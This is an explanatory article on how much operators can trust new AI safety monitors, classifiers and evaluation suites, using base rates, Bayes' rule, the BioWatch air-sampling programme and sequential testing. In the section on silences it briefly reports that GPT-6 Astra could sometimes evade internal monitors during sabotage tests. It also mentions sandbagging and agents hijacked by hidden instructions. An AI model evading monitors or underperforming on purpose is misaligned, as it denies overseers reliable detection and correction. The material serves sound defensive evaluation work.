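# How much operators should trust new AI safety tools in their first months of use

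## What are AI safety tools, and what does it mean to trust one?

An AI safety tool is software or a set of tests for detecting or measuring dangerous behaviour by an AI system, or misuse by its users. There are three main kinds. A monitor checks what an AI system does in use and flags anything that looks wrong. A classifier labels a request or an answer as allowed or blocked, usually during the conversation. An evaluation suite uses scored tests to estimate what a model can or will do. Developers often deploy new tools before anyone has measured their error rates in real use, so the people who act on their output in the first months have to decide how much to trust it.

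### What goes in and what comes out

All three kinds are used with GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for that release, describes them in some detail.

The monitor covers agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating other software. It checks the conversation, the agent's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out before it answers or acts) for signs that the agent has departed from the user's instructions, for instance by moving sensitive data without authorisation. If it detects a potentially severe problem, it can automatically pause or end the conversation. In some products the user then reads an explanation and decides whether to resume. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their security teams. Because the monitor runs alongside the agent's work, a harmful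 action may be complete before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI's customer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, therefore lists steps for a person to take after a stop: halting further actions, keeping the records, comparing what the agent did with what it was meant to do, and reviewing any changes already made.

OpenAI calls its classifier a "misuse monitor." A fast first stage checks whether a message touches on biological and chemical risks or on cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model decides where the response falls in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, another layer reads the numerical activity inside the model as it writes. If the pattern looks dangerous, the system holds back the text while a separate check decides whether to release it. The system blocks responses without human review, although people may later review accounts that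 cross a risk threshold.

FrontierCyber, from the security company Irregular, is an example of an evaluation suite. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, inside sealed test environments. Astra solved 86 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34; neither solved any of the seven hardest. People use scores like these to decide whether to release a model and with what protections. The scores don't block anything themselves, but an error in the suite can lead to a mistake in a decision that affects every user.

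### Who operates them

An operator is the person or team that runs a tool and acts on its output, while the developer is whoever built it. Sometimes both work for the same firm. *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a March 2026 post by a member of OpenAI's staff, describes such a case. A monitor built on the company's strongest model covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and sent the more severe cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the review took place after each session had ended. Safety staff in this position see about as much as any operator can. They can read the whole transcript behind a flag and change the monitor if they dislike what they find.

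A company or hospital that buys a guardrail (a protective filter around a model) has much less information to judge it by. It cannot see the vendor's training data, so it cannot tell whether its own traffic resembles that data. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports similar complaints from workshops that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in 2025. One participant asked whether commercial monitoring tools existed and added, "Has anyone assessed them?" The workshops and the literature both pointed to a lack of trusted standards for such tools. Buyers may also be unable to check an alarm. OpenAI, for example, cannot always give customers a detailed explanation of why its monitor stopped a conversation, because of its privacy commitments.

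A government evaluator, such as the UK AI Security Institute, tests models built by others, and its findings depend on what the developer lets it see. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams had to find a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed.

### Four outcomes and four ratios

Whoever the operator is, every case that a monitor or classifier examines ends in one of four ways. A flag on a harmful case is a hit, and a harmful case without a flag is a miss. A flag on a harmless case is a false alarm, and a harmless case without one is a correct silence. Suppose a classifier examines 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful:

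| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 hits | 4 misses | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 false alarms | 931 correct silences | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 2% (20 of 1,000). Recall is the share of harmful cases that the tool flags, here 80% (16 of 20). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 5% (49 of 980). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here about 25% (16 of 65). The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which in this example is about 75% (49 of 65).

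Recall and the false-positive rate measure how the tool performs at one setting on one kind of traffic. The base rate depends only on the traffic. Precision depends on all three, through Bayes' rule, so the same classifier can have good precision at one company and poor precision at another.

A developer's tests can provide recall and the false-positive rate without the other two measures. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tried harmful and benign requests on Astra with its safeguards switched on. OpenAI reports that the system refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio had marked for refusal and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. That is a recall of about 83% and a false-positive rate just under 5% for the model and its safeguards together; the classifier's own figures could differ. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 66.2% of the marked requests and allowed 99% of the benign ones, so Astra's higher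 recall came with a false-positive rate nearly five times as high. These results don't give the precision in live use, because SecureBio chose how many harmful requests to include.

An evaluation suite fits the same table once somebody sets a pass mark. A dangerous model that scores as safe is then a miss.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Engineers and psychologists were asking how far to trust the output of machines, mostly autopilots and control-room systems, long before AI safety was a field. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews that work and defines trust as an attitude, specifically the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to loss. Reliance is behaviour, and it doesn't always follow from trust. An operator may trust a tool and still leave it off because there is no time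 to engage it or because the effort outweighs the benefit. Operators may also rely on a tool they don't trust. For example, four reviewers with ten thousand alerts a day will let software sort them whether or not they trust it.

Lee and See place trust between belief and action. For an operator of a safety tool, trust can mean the belief about how well the tool will perform, because belief is the part that evidence can correct. Operators rely on the tool when they let its output change what they do, including when they drop other checks. Trustworthiness is how well the tool actually performs in the operator's particular use. Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness.

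In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, which is overreliance on automation, from disuse, which is neglect of it. (Misuse here means an operator's mistake, not the criminal use that classifiers are meant to stop.) Lee and See give an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers, which undermined their potential benefit. With a safety tool, misuse might be a laboratory cancelling its manual review because the monitor has raised few alerts, and disuse might be a security team sending alerts to a folder nobody opens. Parasuraman and Riley wrote that disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, which often result from a threshold set without considering the base rate. Operators could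 easily come to ignore the classifier in the table, since three out of four of its alerts are false.

Trust can also be poorly calibrated because it is too general. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for trust that varies across a system's functions instead of applying to the whole system. Operators need this kind of trust with Astra's monitor. OpenAI does not run the monitor on one of its older programming interfaces, and on certain requests through a newer one, the monitor can send an alert but cannot pause the conversation. A customer who trusts the monitor as a whole will be wrong about at least one of these cases.

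Lee and See list three bases for an operator's trust in a tool: its record of performance, an understanding of how it works, and knowledge of the purpose for which its designers made it. A new tool has almost no record in live use. A laboratory's own staff can still rely on knowing how it works, but a buyer often has only the vendor's account of its purpose. Lee and See warn that trust with a single basis tends to be volatile.

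Nobody can observe trustworthiness directly, either. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) presents a chatbot that tracks calibration by subtracting the system's estimated trustworthiness from the user's estimated trust, and warns when the gap grows too wide. The program never observes either quantity. When the researchers examined their own design, they found that the trustworthiness estimate started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the task at hand. An operator who adopts a vendor's test score on the first day has a similar starting point.

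### Trusting an alarm and trusting a silence

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguished two responses to a warning system, compliance and reliance. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the relation between reliance and compliance*, define compliance as the tendency to act when an alert comes and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting as long as none does. The ordinary word "reliance" covers both, so "trust in a tool's alarms" and "trust in its silences" are clearer terms.

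An operator can measure precision by having a reviewer check the flagged requests. In the example above, the reviewer would read 65 requests and find that 16 were harmful. Recall is harder to measure because the four misses are among the 935 requests that the tool didn't flag, which nobody had a reason to read. To find any of them, the operator has to read a sample of those requests or wait for the harm to surface some other way. The operator can also estimate recall with seeded tests, which are known harmful cases placed in the live stream.

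Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, met this difficulty in 2026 while searching its own records for cybersecurity incidents. An early search missed a set of transcripts in which the model had had internet access. Staff noticed them in August during unrelated work, while gathering material to share with METR, an outside evaluation group, and found a fourth incident there. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents. The second search deserves more trust than the first, but its failure to find incidents in the other 472 million transcripts is informative only if the first stage flags most real incidents, and finding four known ones again is weak evidence that it does.

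A lack of alerts can also mean that the tool did not cover the activity. The 0.1% of internal traffic outside OpenAI's coverage came mostly from bespoke or local setups, and a lack of alerts is no evidence about what happened there. For the rest, *How we monitor internal coding agents* reported no real case of sabotage, scheming or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). A reader objected that the monitor had been shown to catch what employees also reported, which is a low bar, and asked how it performed against behaviour designed to evade it. An OpenAI researcher replied that the models seemed very easy to monitor and unable to control their chains of thought, and that deliberately attacking the monitor was now a high priority. By September that argument had weakened. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra controlled its chain of thought better than its predecessor and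 could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. Those results come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade, but they are still a reason to give a lack of alerts less weight with Astra than with the models of March.

### The early operational period

A tool's early operational period runs from its first live use until the operator knows its error rates in that use well enough for the decision at hand. A fixed number of weeks would be a poor definition because the time needed varies between tools. A classifier that screens a million requests a day may produce enough checkable alarms for its operator to estimate its precision within days. A sabotage monitor may run for a year without a real case to detect, and unless someone has planted test cases, its operator will know no more about its recall than on the first day.

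How much to trust a tool depends as much on the decision it is used for as on the tool itself. An operator needs to know very little about a monitor before starting to read its alerts, but a great deal before ending the manual review it might replace. The early period can therefore be over for trusting a monitor's alerts but far from over for treating a lack of alerts as evidence that nothing is wrong.

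A tool's first months of use can also start again when a new model is released. Internal activity patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes its activity-reading classifiers separately for each one. OpenAI had used the design since GPT-5.6 Sol, but the version for Astra was new when Astra was released. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the government workshops said the pace of vendors' releases was itself an obstacle to monitoring.

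Keeping a new tool idle until all this is settled would not work, because much of the missing knowledge comes only from use. Tests before release take place mostly in controlled settings, which, Rao and colleagues write, cannot account for real-world conditions. Operators can partly fill this gap with shadow mode, running the tool on live traffic without acting on its output. This yields evidence with little risk of disruption, but any harm the tool detects still goes ahead. Operators can also hold back the AI system itself. OpenAI restricted internal use of Astra for a time before letting more of its staff run it as a coding agent. It used what it learned to shape the monitor for outside customers, though their work and habits differ from those of its staff.

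Running a tool is also a smaller commitment than relying on it. OpenAI describes its monitor as an additional layer and the training of the model as the main protection. An operator who takes the same view can act on alarms from the first day and keep every other check in place. False alarms can still be very disruptive. When the monitor stops a customer's agent running through OpenAI's API, the customer has no general way to resume the conversation. But the customer can see and count these stops.

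## What does an alarm or a silence from a new tool tell an operator?

Before anyone has reviewed an alarm, an operator can estimate how likely a flagged or silent session is to be harmful, using rough figures for the new monitor's recall, its false-positive rate and the base rate of harmful sessions.

### From error rates to the chance of harm

True alarms make up recall × base rate of all traffic, and false alarms make up false-positive rate × (1 − base rate). Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives Bayes' rule for precision:

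precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The same reasoning gives the chance that a session is harmful although the tool stayed silent:

chance of harm after a silence = ((1 − recall) × base rate) / ((1 − recall) × base rate + (1 − false-positive rate) × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a service handles a million sessions a day, 20 of them harmful, and its monitor has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The monitor flags 19 of the harmful sessions and about 1,000 of the harmless ones, so its precision is just under 2%. Of the roughly 999,000 sessions it does not flag, one is harmful.

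On these figures, an alarm is more informative than it looks, and a silence is less so. Before monitoring, a session has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being harmful. An alarm raises that chance more than 900-fold, to about 1 in 54, although nearly all alarms are still false. A silence lowers it from 20 in a million to one in a million, but that figure is low mostly because harm is rare. Even with the monitor off, 99.998% of sessions would be harmless. The better measure of a silence is the share of harmful sessions that the monitor misses, here 5%, or one a day. With a recall of 50%, it would miss ten a day, yet a silent session would still be harmful only about once in 100,000.

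The precision figure is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. The table compares the same monitor at 0.1% and at 0.01%:

| | False-positive rate 0.1% | False-positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms a day | 19 | 19 |
| False alarms a day | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| Precision | 1.9% | 16% |
| Harmful sessions missed a day | 1 | 1 |

The two rates differ by nine harmless sessions in every 10,000. A developer who tried the monitor on 1,000 harmless sessions before launch would expect one false alarm at the higher rate and could easily get none, so the developer could not tell from this test which rate applied. The base rate of harmful sessions matters as much and is often as uncertain. With 200 harmful sessions a day instead of 20, precision at the higher false-positive rate would also be about 16%.

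Operators also cannot use the daily number of alarms to tell how much harm there is. On a day with no harmful sessions, this monitor would still raise about 1,000 alarms. That number would vary by about 30 from day to day by chance, which is enough to hide the absence of the 19 true alarms.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

Whether a precision of 2% is good enough depends on what the operator does with the alarm. Write C_fa for the cost of acting on a harmless session and C_miss for the cost of leaving a harmful one alone, and let p be the chance that the flagged session is harmful. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fa, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is therefore cheaper when

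p > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss)

In the example there are 19 true alarms to 1,000 false ones, so acting on an alarm is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 53 times as bad as a false alarm (1,000 / 19). At the lower false-positive rate, a miss needs to be only just over 5 times as bad.

C_fa depends on how the operator responds to an alarm, so the same alarm can justify a mild response but not a drastic one. Suppose a harmful session costs $10,000 if nobody stops it, reviewing a harmless session takes $20 of staff time, and blocking a harmless customer costs $500 in lost work and goodwill. A review is then worthwhile when the chance of harm exceeds 0.2%, and a block when it exceeds 4.8%. An alarm with a 1.9% chance of harm should go to a reviewer while the session continues. Blocking every flagged session would cost about $500,000 a day in false alarms to prevent $190,000 of harm. With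 the lower false-positive rate, false alarms would cost only $50,000 a day, and blocking would be well worth it. The case for automatic blocking at launch therefore depends on the false-positive rate, which the launch tests may have measured badly.

Blocking at 1.9% also becomes the right choice once missing a harmful session costs more than about $26,000. This is the reasoning behind a safety margin against catastrophic misuse.

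The rule leaves out timing and staffing. If the harm is complete before the reviewer opens the file, the review prevents little of it, and the C_miss in the formula should be smaller. At ten minutes each, 1,019 reviews a day would take 170 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. A team of four could read fewer than 200. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a study of detectors for failures by AI agents, recommends choosing the threshold from the number of alerts that a team can handle. Raising the threshold to fit the team will usually lower recall too, which means more misses.

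Reading one silent session at random costs $20 and prevents, on average, one cent of harm, so the rule weighs heavily against it. Operators still need to read some silent sessions, but they should count the expense as the cost of learning the tool's recall.

### Why benchmark scores mislead

Developers usually test detectors on data in which harmful cases are common. On a benchmark of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless sessions, the example monitor would catch 950 of the harmful sessions and raise one false alarm. Its accuracy (the share of all cases it labels correctly) would be over 97% and its precision 99.9%, yet 98% of its alarms on live traffic are false. Accuracy is also misleading on live traffic, because a monitor that never flags anything would score 99.998%, higher than the example monitor's 99.9%.

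*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can predict, from the early steps of an agent's work, that an unethical action is coming. It scores models by F1, which combines precision and recall. Because half the test cases are unethical, a monitor that flags every case scores 0.667, even though it would be useless in live use. Qwen3-0.6B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, got this same score in all five subject areas, well ahead of three purpose-built safety models, whose averages were between 0.175 and 0.261.

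Detectors for AI agents are often evaluated on unrealistic test mixes. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of tools that look for hijacked or otherwise abnormal agents. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied the share. The researchers then tested their own detectors at lower attack rates. One had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that a randomly chosen attacked session would score higher than a randomly chosen clean one about 88% of the time. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. An attacked session was only about four times as likely as a clean one to trigger an alert, compared with 950 times for the monitor in the worked example, where the base rate was also a thousand times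 lower than 2%.

These detectors were fairly simple, and their results do not directly apply to the best commercial monitors. But Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that asks a language model whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user never set. Running on an open model, it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on one benchmark, yet at a 2% attack rate, only 9.6% of its alarms would have been correct.

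When the base rate is low, the tool with the higher benchmark score can give less reliable alarms. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared detectors of AI-generated images and found that a combination of detectors scored better on the benchmark than a single detector but had 9.4 times its false-positive rate. If 1% of images were synthetic, about 13% of the combination's alarms would be correct, compared with about 57% of the single detector's.

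An operator can estimate a tool's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, by putting its benchmark recall and false-positive rate into Bayes' rule with a live base rate. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) tested this on three pools of data. In the two where true cases were common, a detector's precision averaged 95.5%. In the third, where true cases made up 10.5% of the pool, precision fell to 18.3%, close to the 17.7% that Bayes' rule had predicted.

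The base-rate correction works only if the error rates hold in the new setting. In *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026), a study of tools that find bad practice in software build scripts, a detector's false-positive rate was 9.5% on the main benchmark and 14.9% on a set of historical scripts. Its precision was 71.7%, modestly below the predicted 77.9%. Abbasi and colleagues found a much worse case, in which detectors trained on one agent benchmark ranked sessions from another no better than chance, a problem that no base-rate correction can fix.

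Operators also need to reset thresholds in live use, as Sinha (2026) says of his own results in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*. He tested monitors that try to predict whether an agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and found that a monitor can rank cases well but still classify them badly at a given threshold. One monitor ranked 200 recorded cases almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. It classified 98% of them correctly with the threshold at 0.453, but only 20% at the conventional midpoint of 0.5, because none of the 160 attacked cases scored that high. About half the cases in his main test were unsafe, and he writes that anyone deploying such monitors needs to set thresholds on separate data, set a limit on false positives, and re-estimate error rates at the live base rate. Another of his results shows that a small trial can be misleading, since one monitor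 raised no false alarms on clean cases in a first batch of 60 sessions but flagged 18 of 40 clean cases in the full test.

Operators can sometimes reset a threshold with little data. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a general-purpose detector of alignment failures on 31 benchmarks. Its median AUROC was 0.905, but its estimated probabilities didn't match how common failures were in each benchmark. Choosing a new threshold with ten labelled examples raised the median F1 from 0.706 to 0.793. But on the benchmarks whose labels the researchers had validated, this made the score slightly worse. Ten examples are also easier to find in a benchmark than in live traffic. Ten sessions drawn at random from the worked example would almost certainly all be harmless.

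### BioWatch

For more than twenty years, the US government has run BioWatch, which samples city air for germs that terrorists might release. The base rate of such releases is close to zero. President George W. Bush announced the program in January 2003, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had collectors in 20 metropolitan areas within 80 days. Technicians take the filters to laboratories, which test them for the DNA of a handful of dangerous organisms. If a screening test is positive, the laboratory checks other stretches of the organism's DNA, and if those match too, it declares a "BioWatch Actionable Result."

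Laboratories declared 149 of these from 2003 through 2014. None had any link to an attack or a threat to public health, according to *Biosurveillance* (2015), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. With no attacks to find, the system had a precision of zero, even though false alarms were very rare per test. DHS's chief medical officer, Alexander Garza, put the number of tests at 7 million, as CIDRAP News' *Public health officials respond to critique of BioWatch* (2012) reported. On that figure, 149 false alarms would amount to a false-positive rate of roughly 0.002%, about one-fiftieth of the 0.1% in the worked example.

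All 149 results came from the tests for Brucella and the bacterium that causes tularemia. Most involved the tularemia test, and experts attributed these to harmless relatives of the bacterium that live in the environment. Before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to measure how common those relatives were. A Pentagon working group had started to study how often such germs occur in nature, but officials disbanded it before the launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The biodefender that cries wolf* (2012). DHS therefore knew almost nothing about the false-positive rate in ordinary city air when BioWatch began.

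Local officials came to treat a BioWatch alert only as a reason to investigate. In Denver in August 2008, a sampler at the Democratic National Convention signalled tularemia on the day of Barack Obama's acceptance speech. The state's own samplers had found nothing, and hospitals had no unusual cases. State workers quietly collected soil and water samples, which also tested clean, and officials closed the matter after six hours. The Los Angeles Times found that, as of July 2012, state and local authorities had never ordered an evacuation or handed out emergency medicine because of a BioWatch result.

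This follows the cost rule for cases where precision is very low and the drastic response is very expensive, since telephone calls and extra samples cost far less than clearing a stadium. The checks in Denver were also useful because they came from different sources. Repeating a test adds little if the same fault can produce the same result each time. During the 2002 Winter Olympics, an early version of the system reported anthrax at Salt Lake City's airport, and officials heard that four retests had also been positive, but a final round of testing was negative.

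Investigating first still carried a risk, because BioWatch was meant to get people treated before they fell ill. After samplers on and near the National Mall in Washington signalled tularemia in September 2005, federal officials debated for days. Scientists from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began to alert hospitals six days after the first results, when many of the weekend's visitors had left town. No one turned out to be sick, but in a real attack the delay would have used up much of the time for treating people before they fell ill.

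DHS rejected the term "false alarm." Garza argued that the samplers had detected real, naturally occurring organisms, and compared BioWatch to a smoke detector, which responds to burnt toast as well as a house fire. On this view, experts had to decide what a detection meant. Garza also counted only 37 detections, while the Los Angeles Times' *BioWatch's chief aim is off-target, U.S. security officials say* (2013) reported 149 by late 2012. CDC officials and other experts called the results false positives, and the GAO's review contradicted the department's public position, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can't be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015) noted.

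The department was partly right, because whether an alarm is false depends on what the operator takes it to mean. Many of the 149 alarms probably did reflect matching DNA on a filter, but none justified giving a crowd antibiotics. The smoke detector comparison is generous, though, since burnt toast does produce smoke, whereas many of the tularemia detections were apparently of a different, harmless bacterium.

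Monitors for AI agents can lead to the same kind of dispute. One of Sinha's monitors flagged all 141 cases in which an agent then took an unsafe action, and all 99 in which the agent had read the attacker's instructions but did not carry them out. Its developer could fairly say that all 240 alarms detected real attacks, but if an operator had stopped the agent each time, 99 of those stops would have been unnecessary. Operators can avoid the dispute by deciding how they will respond to an alarm and counting an alarm as true only if it warranted that response.

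Some local officials defended BioWatch on more practical grounds. David Persse, Houston's public health authority, told CIDRAP News that it gave him early information he could weigh against everything else happening in the city. He valued getting a number from the laboratory and worried that a proposed automated replacement would report only positive or negative. An AI monitor that gives a score has the same advantage over one that only flags a problem, because a reviewer can start with the highest-scoring alarms.

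In 2011 and 2012, DHS adopted a stricter cut-off for a positive result and new tests that could distinguish the tularemia bacterium from its relatives. After the last of these changes, in December 2012, there were no further actionable results through the end of 2014. The changes may well have made a BioWatch alarm more credible, but GAO did not analyse the cause of the drop and noted that the yearly numbers had varied widely before.

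Their effect on the reliability of silences is less clear. A stricter cut-off generally makes a test less sensitive, and nobody knew how sensitive the whole system already was. DHS could not release live pathogens in a city, so it relied on sealed chambers, substitute organisms and computer models. In 12 years, it had not set performance requirements that would connect those results to its stated aim of detecting an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties. Two quiet years were therefore weak evidence that BioWatch would have caught an attack. Hospitals weren't filling with patients, which was better evidence that no attack had happened.

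BioWatch still monitors more than 30 cities. Mauroni (2026), in *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, writes that nobody wanted to shut it down, despite its flaws, because it might one day detect a real attack. When a missed attack could kill thousands of people, that possibility can justify paying for the samplers even if their recall is low, but it wouldn't justify cutting back the disease reporting that might catch what they miss.

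## How much can the first weeks of operation show?

After a few weeks with a new tool, an operator has some evidence independent of the developer. Reviewers have read the tool's alarms, testers may have planted known harmful cases to see whether the tool catches them, and perhaps nothing has visibly gone wrong. A clean record is stronger evidence if the tool had many chances to fail and someone would have noticed a failure.

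### Sixty tests without a miss

Suppose an operator runs 60 seeded tests and the tool flags them all. Its miss rate, the share of harmful cases it fails to flag, could be zero, but it could also be a few per cent. A tool with miss rate m flags any one test with probability 1 − m, so it flags n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − m)^n. To find the highest miss rate that fits a clean record reasonably well, statisticians usually set this probability at 5% and solve for m:

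(1 − m)^n = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 60 tests the exact formula gives 4.9%, so the operator can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 4.9%. A tool with a higher miss rate would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of passing all 60.

Higher recall takes many more tests to show, and a single miss raises the number by more than half:

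| Recall to show, at 95% confidence | Tests if none is missed | Tests if one is missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The 4.9% is a ceiling on the miss rate, not an estimate of it. A tool that misses 1% of harmful cases has a 55% chance of getting through 60 tests without a miss, and one that misses 2% has a 30% chance, so passing does little to distinguish a very good tool from a fairly good one. A good tool can also fail a more demanding test. A tool with exactly 99% recall has only a 5% chance of getting through 299 tests without a miss, and even one with 99.9% recall has only a 74% chance.

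### What the operator believed beforehand

The rule of three uses only the test results. Bayesian statistics also uses what the operator believed before the tests, expressed as a probability distribution called a prior. For a rate such as the miss rate, a convenient prior is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose average is a / (a + b). After x misses and y catches, the updated distribution is Beta(a + x, b + y).

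An operator with no idea how good the tool is might start with Beta(1, 1), which treats every miss rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After sixty catches, this becomes Beta(1, 61), with an expected miss rate of 1.6% and a 95% chance that the true rate is below 4.8%, almost the same limit as before.

Another operator, impressed by the vendor's benchmark, starts with Beta(1, 199), which has an average of 0.5%. The two react very differently to bad news:

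| Expected miss rate | Flat prior, Beta(1, 1) | Optimistic prior, Beta(1, 199) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tests | 50% | 0.5% |
| After 60 catches and no misses | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| After 57 catches and 3 misses | 6.5% | 1.5% |

In the last row, the tool missed 5% of the tests, yet the optimistic operator still expects it to miss only 1.5% of harmful cases. The optimistic prior has the same effect as adding 198 successful tests to the flat one, which would be justified if somebody had run that many tests on similar traffic. A benchmark score is usually much weaker evidence, since Abbasi and colleagues found detectors that did no better than chance when moved from one agent benchmark to another. An operator can do the calculation with both priors. If they lead to different decisions, the choice still depends on the vendor's claims rather than the operator's own tests.

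### Why false alarms are quicker to measure than misses

A busy monitor produces evidence about its false alarms every day. The monitor in the earlier example raises about 1,000 false alarms in a million sessions, so operators can distinguish a false-positive rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01% after a single day of live use. Reviewers can estimate precision from a random sample of the alarms.

One in a million silent sessions is a miss. If reviewers read 10,000 silent sessions chosen at random, they have a 99% chance of finding no misses. If the monitor's recall were 50% instead of 95%, there would be ten misses per million silent sessions, and the reviewers would still have a 90% chance of finding none. At $20 a session, the review would cost $200,000 and would barely help the operator tell whether the monitor's recall was 95% or 50%.

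By the rule of three, a clean audit of 10,000 silent sessions shows only that fewer than 0.03% of such sessions, or 300 in a million, are harmful. This example has 20 harmful sessions a day in total, so the audit could not rule out a monitor that missed all of them.

### Looking for misses more efficiently

Seeded tests make up for the shortage of harmful cases by supplying them. An operator with 299 such cases could run them all in an afternoon. The result applies to live use only if the seeded cases are like the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) wrote in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that software test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs in operational use, and that nobody could predict a program's reliability in one environment by testing it in another. This condition is especially hard to meet for misuse, because attackers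 try many approaches and keep the ones that work, so their later attempts will include more of the cases that the tool misses.

The tests also have to be independent. Suppose a tester writes 12 attacks and makes five versions of each by changing names and wording. If the tool always treats the five versions alike, the 60 tests provide only as much evidence as 12, and the tool's miss rate could still be as high as 22% even if it catches every attack.

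Operators can also use the tool's own scores to choose which silent sessions to read. If 80% of misses are among the 10,000 sessions that scored just below the threshold, reviewers who read 9,000 of these and 1,000 of the other 990,000 would expect to find 0.72 misses a day, 72 times as many as from a random sample of the same size. To estimate the total number of misses, they have to weight each miss they find by the inverse of its chance of being picked, so a miss from the top group counts as 1.1 misses and one from the rest as 990. This method assumes that harmful sessions get at least somewhat raised scores even when the tool doesn't flag them. An attack of a kind that the tool does not recognise at all may score near zero. Reviewers read the 1,000 low-scoring sessions to look for such attacks, but they will almost certainly not find one on any given day.

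Operators can also estimate a tool's recall by running a second detector, using a method that ecologists developed to count animals. If the second detector finds 30 sessions over some weeks that reviewers confirm as harmful, and the first tool had flagged 24 of them, the first tool's recall is about 80%. This estimate assumes that the two detectors miss cases independently, so that the 30 sessions are a fair sample of all the harmful ones.

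That assumption is usually wrong, in a way that makes detectors look better than they are. Littlewood and Strigini explain why by discussing systems that run several versions of a program, written by separate teams in the hope that they will not all fail together. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably hard, so the other versions are more likely to fail on it too. Experiments found that using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply. Suppose half of all harmful sessions are easy, so that each detector catches 95% of them, and half are hard, so that each catches 30%. True recall is 62.5%, but comparing the detectors would put it at 79%. Two monitors built on the same language model could overlap even more. A check from outside the software, such as customer complaints or fraud losses, is less likely to share their weaknesses, though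 it will find only the harms that people notice.

### When to stop testing

Operators usually check test results as they come in rather than waiting until a fixed number of tests is done, and this can make the statistics misleading. A tool that misses 5% of harmful cases has a 4.6% chance of passing 60 tests in a row. If the operator blames each failure on a bad batch and starts again with a new batch of 60, it has a 61% chance of passing at least one of 20 batches.

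During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out a stopping rule that lets an operator check the results after every test. The operator first chooses an acceptable miss rate, say 1%, and an unacceptable one, say 5%. After each test, the operator calculates how many times more likely the results so far would be if the tool's miss rate were 5% than if it were 1%. This ratio starts at 1. A miss multiplies it by 5 (0.05 / 0.01), and a catch multiplies it by about 0.96 (0.95 / 0.99). If the operator will tolerate roughly a 5% chance of error in each direction, they reject the tool when the ratio reaches 19, accept it when the ratio falls to 1/19, and keep testing in between.

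With these settings, the tool passes after 72 catches with no misses, and each miss raises the required number of catches by 39. It fails if the second miss comes within the first eight tests or the third within the first 48. On average, the rule needs about 107 tests to reach a decision on a good tool and about 64 on a bad one, compared with 181 for a fixed test with the same error limits. Bad tools therefore tend to fail early, which is useful when people already rely on them.

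Once the tool passes, the operator can say that a tool with a 5% miss rate would have had only about a 5% chance of passing, no matter how often anyone checked the results. The tests must still be representative and independent, and the tool must not change during testing. Testing can take a long time if the true miss rate is between the two chosen values, so operators usually also need to set a maximum number of tests.

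### From a clean past to a safe future

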